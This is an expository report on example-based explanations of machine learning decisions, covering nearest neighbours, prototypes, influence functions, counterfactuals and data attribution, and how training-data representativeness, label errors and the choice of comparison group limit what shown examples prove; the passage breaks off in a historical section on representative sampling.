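# Training-data representativeness and inclusiveness as assumptions behind example-based explanations of machine learning decisions

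## Example-based explanations and what they take for granted about the data

An example-based explanation explains a machine learning decision by pointing to particular cases, usually past ones. A bank might tell a loan applicant about an earlier borrower with similar finances who defaulted, and a hospital program might show a doctor the old scans that most resemble a new patient's. The technique is part of explainable AI, a field that tries to make the outputs of machine learning systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey of such methods, gives a psychological reason for their appeal, which is that people already learn and reason from examples and so find them natural as explanations.

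But a past case is only as informative as the records it comes from. Those records may leave out whole groups of people, include them in the wrong proportions, or contain wrong outcomes. Somebody also has to decide who counts as similar to whom. The person who receives the explanation typically sees only one of the records.

### Nora and Aron

In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2021) describes a company that uses an algorithm to assess job candidates. Nora, a competent candidate, is rejected on the algorithm's recommendation. She wants an explanation based on facts, not merely a coherent story. The company could point to Aron, who got the position and whose CV is very similar to hers, except that he had stayed longer in his previous jobs.

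The recommendation is based on a *training set*, a collection of past cases. Each case has a list of *features* (here, CV items such as education and length of previous employment) and a *label*, the recorded outcome (here, how well the employee performed). A learning procedure searches the training set for patterns that connect features with labels and produces a *model*, a function that takes a new person's features and returns a prediction. The *target population* is everyone the company will use the model to make predictions about, here future applicants, including Nora.

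The terms "population" and "label" sound more definite than they are. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, notes that statisticians treat a population as a probability distribution, in effect a fixed table with a weight on each row, whereas real populations change, sometimes fast. Labels are also uncertain, because nobody measures "a good employee" directly. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, observes that a firm that relies on performance reviews inherits any biases its managers had when they wrote them. Sales figures may reflect customers' prejudices, even though they look more objective.

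The distinction between a decision and a label also shows a gap in the Aron explanation. The model predicts performance, but Nora learns only that Aron got the job. Unless the company also tells her how he performed, his case gives her no evidence about what the model predicts. Kasirzadeh also doesn't specify whether Aron's record helped train the model or whether he is another applicant the model scored. The survey of natural examples covers only cases taken directly from the training data. If Aron is such a case, as a past employee, the quality of the records matters most. Under *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to lay users, Aron is a counterfactual example because his features are similar to Nora's but his outcome is different.

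### Six kinds of explanation

Kasirzadeh's framework covers more than examples and has three parts: reasons, values and stakeholders. Reasons are the kinds of explanation one can give for a prediction, values are the ethical and social judgments on which each kind rests, and stakeholders are the people who ask for explanations. They range from developers and applicants to the philosophers, policymakers and social scientists who assess a system from outside. Values matter because an explanation can be true and clear but still bad. If the model uses gender, "because she is a woman" may correctly explain Nora's rejection, but nobody who objects to using gender in hiring should accept it.

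She sorts the reasons into two groups of three. Feature-based explanations relate a person's features to the prediction, and design explanations describe choices people made in building the system.

| Group | Kind | What it cites | In Nora's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Correlational | Features that go together with the prediction | Short stays in past jobs go with low predicted performance |
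| Feature-based | Causal or counterfactual | Features on which the prediction depends | Her ethnicity lowered her score |
| Feature-based | Example-based | A similar or typical case | Aron, with longer tenure, got the job |
| Design | Mathematical | The learning method and the quantity it optimises | The system favours people with a low probability of quitting |
| Design | Representational | The features that stand for a person | The data have no entry for hardship she has overcome |
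| Design | Training-data | The past cases the model learned from | The files cover only applicants under 24 |

Technical writers usually classify explanations differently. *AIDE* (2024), a paper that proposes an example-based method, distinguishes example-based methods, which work out the importance of training cases, from feature-based methods, which work out the importance of words in a text or regions of an image. Kasirzadeh's grouping suits Aron well enough, since comparing him with Nora isolates one feature, tenure. It suits a method that ranks training cases by their influence less well, because such a ranking is already information about the training data. Aron belongs on both sides of her table, because he is a case in the files and the company uses him to make a point about tenure.

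Her main claim about the two groups is that design comes first. Someone has to choose the data, the features and the mathematics before there are any patterns to search for, and only then do feature-based explanations make sense. This is hard to dispute as an account of how models come to exist, since without a training set there is no model and no prediction to explain. It is more contestable as a claim about understanding, because Nora doesn't need to know about optimisation to understand what it means that Aron had longer tenure and got the job.

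Work on everyday explanation gives the sceptic some support here. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) draw on a review of philosophy and psychology to argue that people explain selectively. An event has many causes, and a good explainer mentions only the one or two that bear on the question. Why-questions are also contrastive. Nora asks why the company rejected her rather than hired her, or why it hired Aron instead, and tenure answers her question if it made the difference. On this view, an explanation that omits the training set is no more defective than an explanation of a house fire that omits oxygen.

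But what can stay in the background depends on what the listener wants to know, and a rejected applicant often wants to know whether the decision was sound. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a distinction drawn by the computer scientists Biran and McKeown. An explanation describes how the system arrived at its prediction, while a justification gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct. A justification therefore has to address the training set. If the files on people like Nora are thin or wrong, tenure may be what separated her from Aron in the model and still be a poor reason to reject her. This seems the most defensible version of Kasirzadeh's thesis. She herself allows that a partial explanation may satisfy a particular user, and that an entertainment app that sorts dogs by breed hardly needs all six kinds.

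Selection can also mislead. In another of her examples, a credit card applicant hears that the application would have succeeded with John's age and salary. This explanation is easy to follow, but it lets the card company withhold its main reasons. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly warn that an explainer can make an unjustifiable decision look rational and so discourage people from contesting it. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk objects that when an explanation tells people what they would have to change to get a different result, they can act on the advice but cannot scrutinise it, so they take it on authority. Pamuk identifies five things about a decision that a government might have to justify, and argues that the prevailing methods address only two of them, the handling of the individual case and the decision rule. They leave out, among other things, how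 well the developers trained the algorithm. Mattioli and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, add that small technical changes to an explanation method can introduce quite different assumptions about what an explanation is, which affects the explanation's validity.

### Why this training set and not another

The question in Kasirzadeh's paper that bears most directly on Aron is why a data set about other people should influence the judgment about Nora at all. More exactly, she asks why one training set should affect it, rather than another with a different size or error distribution. She does not define "error distribution", but the natural reading is how mistakes in the records are spread over outcomes, groups and individuals, as distinct from how many there are.

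She discusses size, inclusiveness and error under training-data explanations, along with inductive risk, the chance of being wrong that comes with accepting any uncertain prediction. Under example-based explanations she raises a separate difficulty, the reference class problem, which is how to choose the group with which to compare a person. The paper does not connect the two discussions, but both clearly apply to Aron. Whether the files contain a case like his depends on who is in them, its value as evidence depends on whether they are right about him and people like him, and whether he is a fair comparison for Nora depends on the choice of group.

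Kasirzadeh suggests that if the past cases came from people of more varied cultures and demographic groups, the algorithm might learn different patterns and rate Nora's prospects differently, but she does not say how large these effects might be. The textbook's *Introduction* is similarly general in requiring examples that are numerous enough to reveal subtle patterns, diverse enough to show the different forms a thing can take, and annotated well enough to be reliable. Determining when shortcomings in the data would change the answer for one applicant requires a rule simple enough to calculate with.

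### A hiring rule with numbers

Suppose the firm checks the files of past employees whose recorded features match Nora's, and hires her if the files list more than half of them as successes. Suppose 60% of all applicants with Nora's features would succeed in the job. With ample and accurate data, the recorded share will be close to 60%, so the firm will hire her.

In symbols, write x for Nora's features and Y for the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The quantity that matters is the probability of success given those features,

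η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) = 0.6.

The firm cannot observe η(x). It estimates it from the k matching cases, whose labels are Y₁, …, Yₖ, as

η̂(x) = (Y₁ + … + Yₖ) / k,

and hires when η̂(x) is greater than 1/2.

*Classification* explains that predicting success exactly when its probability exceeds 1/2 minimises the number of mistakes. Hiring everyone in Nora's group is a mistake in 40% of cases, while rejecting everyone is a mistake in 60%. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) gives a general formula for this difference of 0.2. A rule that departs from the best decision at x raises the probability of error there by |2η(x) − 1|, where η(x) is the probability of success at x.

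All this assumes that a bad hire and a missed good one are equally costly. If they are not, the threshold for hiring changes. Hiring from Nora's group costs, on average, 0.4 times the cost of a bad hire, and rejecting costs 0.6 times the cost of missing a good one. A firm that considers a bad hire more than one and a half times as costly as a missed good one would therefore reject her even with perfect data. With equal costs, hiring her is the right decision, though she may still do badly. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives a parallel example in which 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, so anyone guessing gender from that height will be wrong at least 40% of the time.

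Some real systems work by counting similar cases. This is the core of nearest-neighbour methods, an idea that Chen and Shah trace back to Alhazen's *Book of Optics* in the early 11th century. In *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data*, Ye, Yin and colleagues (2024) combined it with deep learning and matched the performance of CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, across 300 datasets of the spreadsheet-like kind that a personnel department keeps. Chen and Shah also discuss how random forests and other large collections of decision trees are weighted nearest-neighbour methods that learn their own measure of distance.

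The rule is also useful here because the matching cases determine the decision. If the firm shows Nora the matching files, she sees the labels that were counted. Kasirzadeh had in mind a deep neural network, which does not count neighbours, so a claim that a displayed case led to its decision would need separate evidence. Even under the simple rule, Aron is a doubtful example, because his tenure differs from Nora's and he enters her count only if the firm loosens its definition of a match.

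Stone's 1977 theorem, presented by von Luxburg and Schölkopf, justifies expecting the right decision from ample data. If the number of neighbours k grows with the number of training cases n, but slowly enough that k/n approaches zero, the error rate of the majority vote approaches that of the best possible rule, whatever the distribution. The framework behind the theorem assumes that the cases are drawn independently from a single distribution, that new applicants come from the same distribution, and that it does not change over time. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give drug discovery as an example of a field that violates independent sampling. Testing a compound is expensive, so chemists select which ones to test, and the compounds with known labels are not a representative sample. A firm that knows the job performance only of people it hired is in a similar position.

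The theorem still holds when labels are wrong, but the vote converges on the best prediction of what the files would record, not of what happened. Adding more such files will not correct this.

The margin in Nora's case is narrow enough for each of these conditions to matter. Suppose there are 100 matching files, 60 for employees who succeeded and 40 for employees who failed. If managers recorded ten of the successes as failures, only 50 of the 100 files show success, which is not more than half, so the firm rejects her. If the files of twenty successful employees are missing, 40 of the remaining 80 show success, and the firm again rejects her. If the firm has only one of these files, chosen at random, Nora has a 40% chance of rejection. If it compares her with a broader group in which fewer than half succeed, it rejects her even if its records are perfect. In all these cases, it is still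 true that Aron had the longer tenure and got the job.

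## What each kind of example shows

Suppose the company doesn't mention Aron and instead shows Nora the file of a former employee whose CV matches hers and who did badly in the job. She could at least conclude that the file exists. She might also conclude that it is part of the reason the model rejected her, that people with her CV tend to do badly, or even that the company was right to turn her down.

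Each of these conclusions depends on a different assumption about the data. Writers on explainable AI have no standard names for these assumptions and often conflate them. The four claims below, and their names, are this report's own and are meant only to organize that work.

| Claim | In Nora's case | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The training set contains a case like yours with this outcome | The record itself |
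| Attribution | These training cases led the model to its decision about you | A faithful account of how the model depends on its training cases |
| Evidential | People like you tend to have this outcome | A sound inference from the training set to the target population |
| Justification | The decision was right or fair because similar cases support it | All of the above, plus accurate labels, a relevant comparison and no selective choice of cases |

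An existence claim is nearly always available, whatever the decision. The 100 files that match Nora's include both successes and failures, so the company could truthfully show her either an encouraging file or a discouraging one. Even a small collection usually contains both. If 60% of people with her features succeed, ten randomly chosen files will include at least one failure more than 99% of the time.

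The other claims are less distinct than they appear in the table. Labels matter to the evidential claim too, because files with wrong labels are evidence only of what managers would record. Justification also depends on attribution when a company defends its model's decision by citing cases, because doing so implies that the model responded to those cases or to a pattern they illustrate. If it didn't, the decision could still be right, but only by luck. A fair decision may require more still, since accurate files can show that a group does badly for reasons nobody should hold against an applicant.

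### Nearest neighbours

The simplest way to find an example is to look for the past cases closest to the new one. A program turns each CV into a list of p numbers, calculates the distance from Nora's list to every other, sorts the results and displays the k closest. The usual starting point is the Euclidean distance,

d(x, x′) = √[(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (xₚ − x′ₚ)²],

where x₁ might be years of education and x₂ average tenure. How much each feature should count is a large question in itself.

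This calculation does not use the model, so the search would return the same neighbours whatever model the company used. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* treats distance between inputs as a way to analyse the data that reveals little about how the model works. Neighbours found this way support an existence claim and, if they are numerous and the sample is sound, an evidential claim. They support an attribution claim only if the model decides by counting neighbours.

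One remedy is to measure distance inside the model. A neural network passes its input through successive layers of numbers before it produces an answer. In 1999, Caruana and colleagues proposed comparing cases by the last of these layers, h(x), using the distance ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖. Two CVs then count as close if the network represents them alike, even if a recruiter would see little resemblance. Other methods weight each feature by its importance to the network. Such examples show which people the model treats alike, but not which training cases produced that behaviour. The survey finds no agreement on which approach is best. It also notes that where the data are sparse, the closest case may not be close.

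### Prototypes and criticisms

Other methods choose examples to summarise a whole dataset. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) developed one such method, MMD-critic, in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. It selects *prototypes*, which are typical cases, and *criticisms*, which the prototypes represent poorly. They argue that prototypes alone rarely convey how varied a dataset is.

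The method relies on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two collections differ. For m prototypes z₁, …, zₘ and n training cases x₁, …, xₙ,

MMD² = (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢⱼ k(zᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here k is a similarity score, close to 1 for nearly identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The first term is large when the prototypes resemble each other, which penalises redundancy. The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many training cases. The last term doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), which uses the method to test other explanations, describes a search that starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever case lowers MMD² the most.

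Suppose the company's files cover 80 people with short stays in past jobs and 20 with long stays, and let k be 1 for two people of the same kind and 0 otherwise. A single short-stay prototype gives MMD² = 0.08, and a single long-stay prototype gives 1.28. The program therefore picks a short-stay employee.

To find criticisms, the program calculates for each remaining case x the difference between its average similarity to the data and its average similarity to the prototypes,

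f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, zⱼ).

A large value, positive or negative, means that the prototypes misrepresent how common cases like x are. The program picks cases with large values as criticisms, using an added term that favours variety among them. For photographs of one dog breed, the criticisms included dogs in costumes. In a pilot study, participants sorting animal photographs into groups were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with random examples. But Wittawat Jitkrittum (2017), in slides with the same title as the paper, points out that the study had only three or four participants, so the differences are weak evidence.

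Prototypes summarise the records, which amounts to a well-organised set of existence claims, but they don't show what the model does with those records. Nematov (2024), in *Intent-Aware Example-Based Explainability*, objects that existing methods build prototypes from the data and the true labels, so the prototypes are not faithful to the model. Prototypes also don't automatically support an evidential claim, because MMD² compares them with the files, not with future applicants. Even if half of all applicants had long stays in past jobs, the program would still choose the short-stay employee.

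### Influence functions

Data attribution directly examines the link between training cases and decisions. *Example-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2026) describes establishing such causal links as the purpose of example-based methods. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) frames the question as a counterfactual about how the prediction would change if a particular training case were different or absent. The obvious way to find out is to delete the case and retrain the model, but doing this for every case usually takes far too much computation.

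Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. Training chooses parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss, a measure of the model's errors on the training cases. If one case z receives a little extra weight ε, the parameters shift at the rate

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, and the minus sign means that the parameters move to fit z better. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Its inverse limits the movement according to how strongly the training data as a whole resist it. The effect on the loss for a new person z* follows from the chain rule:

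I(z, z*) = −∇L(z*, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Deleting a case is equivalent to setting ε = −1/n, so the estimated change in the loss on z* is −I(z, z*)/n.

The formula is easy to check by hand on Nora's 100 matching files. The recorded share of successes can be treated as a model with a single parameter θ and a loss of ½(Y − θ)² for a file with label Y. Then θ̂ is 0.6, the gradient is θ̂ − Y and H is 1. The formula estimates that deleting one success lowers the share by 0.4/100 = 0.004, while deleting one failure raises it by 0.006. The exact changes are 0.00404 and 0.00606. A failure has more influence than a success here because it lies further from the average. But no single file determines the decision, since the company would have to delete 20 successes to change it. For the same reason, an attribution claim that credits a decision to one employee will often be misleading.

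Koh and Liang assume that the loss is smooth and strictly convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that training has found that point. Neural networks violate these assumptions. On images of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. For a small neural network whose training had not converged, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86. Later work is less encouraging. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) highlights the convexity assumption, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

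Influential cases need not look like the case they help to explain. Koh and Liang trained two models to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. One was a support vector machine that responded to raw pixels. Training images had less influence on it the more their pixels differed from those of the test image, and nearby fish helped it recognise a fish. The other was a large neural network, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were dogs, which a search for similar cases would have missed.

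The many alternatives include repeated retraining on random subsets of the data and methods that follow the model through training. They can fail in ways a recipient would not notice. *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) examined an earlier technique that refits the last layer of a network before selecting examples. The examples therefore explained the modified network, not the original. They were also nearly identical for all new images assigned to the same class, which in hiring would mean that every rejected applicant got nearly the same files.

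### Accurate attribution to inaccurate records

Even a perfect attribution method describes only how the model depends on its data. In the earlier case, managers recorded ten successes as failures and the company rejected Nora. Deleting any one of the 50 failure files would raise the recorded share of successes by about 0.005. That figure is correct, but it is the same for the ten false records and the 40 true ones because the calculation uses only features, recorded labels and the model. Employees whose files are missing have no influence score.

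Koh and Liang produced a realistic version of the problem with missing cases. They trained a model on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four, and the new model made wrong predictions for many other children. They then calculated how much each training patient influenced one of these wrong predictions. The four children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patients. Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have been enough to identify the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

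This was an effective diagnosis, but the attribution alone did not show that the data were unrepresentative. The four children would have influenced the model in the same way if three quarters of young diabetic patients really did return to hospital. Koh and Liang knew the data were unrepresentative because they had removed the missing children themselves and could compare the predictions with other children's outcomes.

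Correcting wrong labels also requires outside information. In another experiment, Koh and Liang reversed the labels of 10% of 4,147 emails in a spam dataset and used influence to decide which emails to inspect first. This repaired the data faster than inspecting emails at random or in order of training loss, but the inspector still had to supply the right labels.

Mislabelled and ambiguous cases, which Nematov calls class outliers, can also spoil explanations because they tend to influence many predictions and so often appear where they are irrelevant. His method, AIDE, filters out influential cases that are too unlike the case it is explaining. It can also show cases that pushed the model towards its prediction alongside cases that pushed it away, which makes one-sided selection of examples harder.

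### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Many methods construct an imaginary person for this purpose. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* gives a version restricted to real training cases:

CF(x) = the training case x′ with the smallest d(x, x′) for which g(x′) ≠ g(x),

where g is the model's prediction. The program runs the model on every past case, discards those with the same prediction as Nora and displays the closest of the rest. Aron could be such a case, provided that the model's prediction for him is favourable. His recorded performance plays no part in the search.

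The result supports an existence claim and also shows that the model gives different answers for these two sets of features. It doesn't support an attribution claim, because Aron's record may have contributed almost nothing to the rule that separates him from Nora. It doesn't support an evidential claim either. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which brought the idea into explainable AI, acknowledges that such statements describe a system's beliefs, which "need not reflect reality". For example, longer tenure may have no bearing on how well people do the job.

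Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions behind the belief that such explanations are useful. Their examples mostly concern credit, but the points also apply to Nora. One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Nora can't lengthen the jobs she has already left, and moving to a better-paid job would raise her income but reset her tenure. Another is that an explanation can ignore the rest of her life, although staying in her job to build up tenure might mean passing up better health insurance. A third is that the model is stable, gives yes-or-no answers and responds to each feature in a consistent direction. A model might instead favour people with two to four years in their current job and reject those with five or more, so someone advised to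 build up tenure could stay too long and be rejected.

The remaining assumption concerns the training data directly. To find the nearest counterfactual, a program has to compare features measured in different units, such as years and dollars, and it usually does this by scaling each feature according to its spread in the training set. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make a year of employment equivalent to $5,000 of income and another whose data make it equivalent to $10,000. Suppose an applicant needs either one more year of employment or $8,000 more income. For the first lender, $8,000 counts as 1.6 years, so the explanation mentions employment. For the second, it counts as 0.8 years, so the explanation mentions income, even though both lenders might apply the same decision rule.

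Barocas and colleagues stress that choosing what to disclose also gives the decision maker power. Counterfactuals favour features that are easy to change, so they can conceal that a decision depended largely on race or some other fixed characteristic. This seriously weakens a claim that the explanation justifies the decision, because the applicant sees one comparison and cannot know which others the company could have offered.

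### The dispute over case-based explanation

Jonathan Dodge argues in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (2022) that developers should explain a model by showing similar training cases only if the model is a nearest-neighbour method or something close to it. With any other model, in his view, the explanation misrepresents how the model reached its decision. He adds that users seem to dislike such explanations, that training data may be private or inaccessible, and that the distance between cases means little when the features omit much of what matters. For example, features fully describe a chess position, but a driver's record omits alcohol consumption and appetite for risk.

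His most striking evidence comes from an earlier study in which he and his co-authors generated explanations for a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. A typical explanation was that the training set contained ten individuals identical to a defendant called Iliana, six of whom had reoffended. For 16% of the test cases, however, fewer than half of the identical training cases had the label that the model predicted, so the explanation was evidence against the prediction it was meant to support.

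This damages the attribution claim, because a model that had simply followed the majority of identical cases could not have produced these predictions. The predictions may still have been right, since most models also learn from people whose features are not identical, and the identical cases may be few. If 60% of people with certain features succeed and the files contain only five of them, the chance that most of the five failed is about 32%. A model that predicts success would then be right to contradict its nearest examples. This defence would be much weaker with hundreds of identical cases. An explanation whose examples contradict the decision may also be more useful to a defendant than a persuasive one, because it gives the defendant grounds to ask for a review.

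Dodge also objects that citing cases describes a decision without justifying it, and that the cases are too weak as evidence for the strong claim that the system is fit for its purpose. A statistical model will be right in many cases and wrong in others, so even a good set of supporting examples proves little about it.

In a reply in *Case-Based Explanation*, David Leake (2022) accepts that cases prove nothing but argues that they can still give assurance, provided that similar problems have similar solutions in the domain and the case base is *competent*, meaning that it contains good cases and covers the problems that arise. In one of the studies behind Dodge's point about users, people judged explanations of car insurance decisions that cited one similar driver and her accident. Leake thinks the participants were right to be sceptical, because accidents depend heavily on chance. He expects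 cases to work better for valuing a house.

Leake also separates trust in an answer from trust in a system. He thinks any relevant and reliable cases can support an answer, even if the model never used them. For cases to support trust in the system, he requires the retrieval method to depend on the same factors as the model's decisions. In effect, Dodge attacks the attribution claim and Leake mainly defends the evidential one, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Leake's condition for trusting a system is weaker than full attribution, because a retrieval method can use the model's own measure of similarity and still not identify the cases that shaped the model.

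By Leake's standard, that similar cases should have similar solutions, job performance looks more like car accidents than house prices. If the success rate is 60%, one former employee's outcome is poor evidence about Nora. A count of 60 successes in 100 files is much better evidence, provided the files are sound. Leake's standard therefore seems reasonable for explanations that show a single case but too strict for those that report a rate.

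### Wrapper boxes

If similar cases explain only models that use them, one option is to change the model. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) trains a neural network as usual, then replaces its final decision step with a simpler method, such as nearest neighbours, which makes the decision from the numbers the network produces just before that step. The neighbours that voted are the explanation, and there is no need to estimate their influence on the vote.

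Using nearest neighbours on top of three language models changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every test, whether the task was detecting toxic statements or judging the logical relation between two sentences. But with one of the models, the share of toxic statements the system caught fell from 73.9% to 68.3%, even though overall accuracy rose slightly.

Su and colleagues state that the examples explain the wrapper, not the original network, whose decisions may differ. The explanation is also limited because the network learned its internal representation from all the training data, and that representation determines which examples count as neighbours. Su and colleagues kept it fixed when they tested which training examples would have to be removed to change a decision, so their result covers only the last step of the process. Their nearest-neighbour method found a set of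 such examples for every test case, with a median size of 211 statements in the toxicity data.

A set of 211 statements is also too long for most readers. If the system shows only a few of the neighbours that voted, their majority may differ from the full vote. Su and colleagues suggest choosing the nearest few whose majority agrees with the prediction. This makes the explanation look consistent, but selecting examples this way undermines a justification claim. If 51 of 100 neighbours had failed and Nora saw only three files, all of them failures, she could not tell how close the vote had been. Showing her the count as well would solve most of this problem.

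Faithfulness by design establishes the attribution claim for the final vote, but not the other claims. For example, a wrapper trained on files with wrong labels will faithfully display those labels.

### Tracing language models to their training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches a language model's entire training set for passages that also appear in the model's answer. The system works with the OLMo models, whose training data are public. The training data for one of these models contain 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 3.2 billion documents.

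The program first finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, choosing long ones that contain uncommon words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping passages and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole exchange. The process takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer.

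This kind of example shows the user that matching text exists in the training data. If the model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user can open a web page from the training set that contains the same words and judge whether the page is reliable. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, supporting evidence for it or citations.

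Failing to find a match also does little to prove that the source is missing from the training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other items. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival method on passages longer than 15, because every changed name interrupted the match. The source was in the data, but it no longer came first in the results.

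Attribution claims about language models need a different kind of test. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), researchers check either whether a method predicts the results of retraining models on random parts of the data or whether it ranks known supporting documents first. *TRAK* (2023) reports a test of the second type. The researchers trained a model further on a set of abstracts, identified facts that it got right only afterwards, and tested whether attribution methods could find the abstracts expressing them. This is a sensible check, but an abstract can express a fact without being the reason the model reproduces it.

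Recent results on influence estimates are mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data. *Under the Influence* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for not checking whether highly ranked examples have the property supposed to explain the model's behaviour. A document may score highly because it shares some other feature with the question.

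The strongest support for an attribution claim comes from deleting the attributed documents and retraining the model. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, does this with training examples that have been falsified, for example by replacing "Italy" with "Canada". Removing the ten examples that an attribution method ranked highest for each subject reduced the retrained model's false answers more than removing those chosen by simpler baseline methods. In this setting, attribution methods did find examples that influenced the model's answers. But those examples were false, so a user who took them as evidence for the answer "Canada" would have been misled even though the attribution was correct.

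## When training data are representative

An evidential claim, such as the claim that people with Nora's CV tend to do badly in the job, rests on the assumption that the firm's files are a fair guide to its future applicants. Most people would call such files representative, but statisticians have argued about that word since the 1890s. In several of its established senses, a representative set of files would give Nora very little information about her own chances.

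### Six meanings of "representative"

In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed how writers used the phrase "representative sample". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) sets out the six meanings they found. A firm that calls its personnel files representative could mean any of the six.

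| Meaning | What the firm would be claiming |
|---|---|
| Unsupported praise | The files are good data (it gives no reason) |
| Absence of selective forces | Nothing favoured some people's entry into the files over others' |
| Miniature | The files contain the same proportions of each kind of person as the applicants do |
| Typical or ideal case | This file shows what an ordinary employee is like |
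| Coverage | Every relevant kind of person appears somewhere in the files |
| A sampling method specified later | The word stands in for a description of how the firm collected the files |

A sample can also be representative in one respect but not in another, as *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) notes. Files that match the applicants on age may not match them on education.

These meanings are easy to confuse in an explanation. If the company shows Nora a "representative" former employee, it may mean a typical one, while she may think the files as a whole resemble the applicants. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, warn of a similar confusion over algorithms that condense a dataset into a "representative set". The set represents the dataset, which may not resemble anything outside it.

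Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose three measurable concepts. *Reflection* means that the sample has the same distribution as the target population. *Coverage* means that the sample spans the population's variety, whatever the proportions. *Representatives* are single cases that stand for groups, and one can judge them by how far each group's members lie from its representative.

The first two concepts can conflict. One measure of coverage is entropy, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of the sample in category i. It is highest when all shares are equal. If 80% of applicants had short stays in past jobs and 20% had long ones, files in the same proportions would reflect them perfectly and have an entropy of 0.50. Files split evenly would have a higher entropy, 0.69, but would not reflect the applicants.

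To see which meanings researchers rely on, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read the 108 papers that introduced new datasets in a special track of NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. A paper could count under several meanings. All 108 referred to a sampling method, 66 appealed to coverage, and 41 discussed selective forces, mostly to concede that their data were not representative. Only 15 presented their data as a miniature, and 10 claimed representativeness without justification. Readers therefore can't assume that a dataset described as representative matches the proportions of any population. But evidential claims are about rates, so reflection is the natural sense for them, and "representative" has that sense below unless another is named.

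### From representative samples to representative methods

The Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed in 1895 that governments could learn about a whole country by studying part of it. He hoped the part would be an approximate miniature of the population, and compared them to a small barrel and a large one. He argued that if samples taken from every direction show that the barrels have the same composition, the rest of the small barrel is a guide to the unknown contents of the large one.

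Chasalow and Levy call this hope the ideal of universal representativeness and consider it impossible. Nobody can check every variable, and a perfect miniature would also have to match every combination of variables. Twenty yes-or-no items on a CV allow more than a million combinations, so 100 files cannot reproduce their proportions. A perfect miniature would also have to contain a miniature of itself, and so on without end.

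In the 1920s, the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to select a sample of Italy's 1921 census sheets to keep for future research, because the originals were due to be destroyed. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics would agree with the national figures. The match on those seven averages was satisfactory, but Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, reports that the averages of other characteristics often agreed poorly. Frequency distributions agreed worse still, even for the original seven characteristics.

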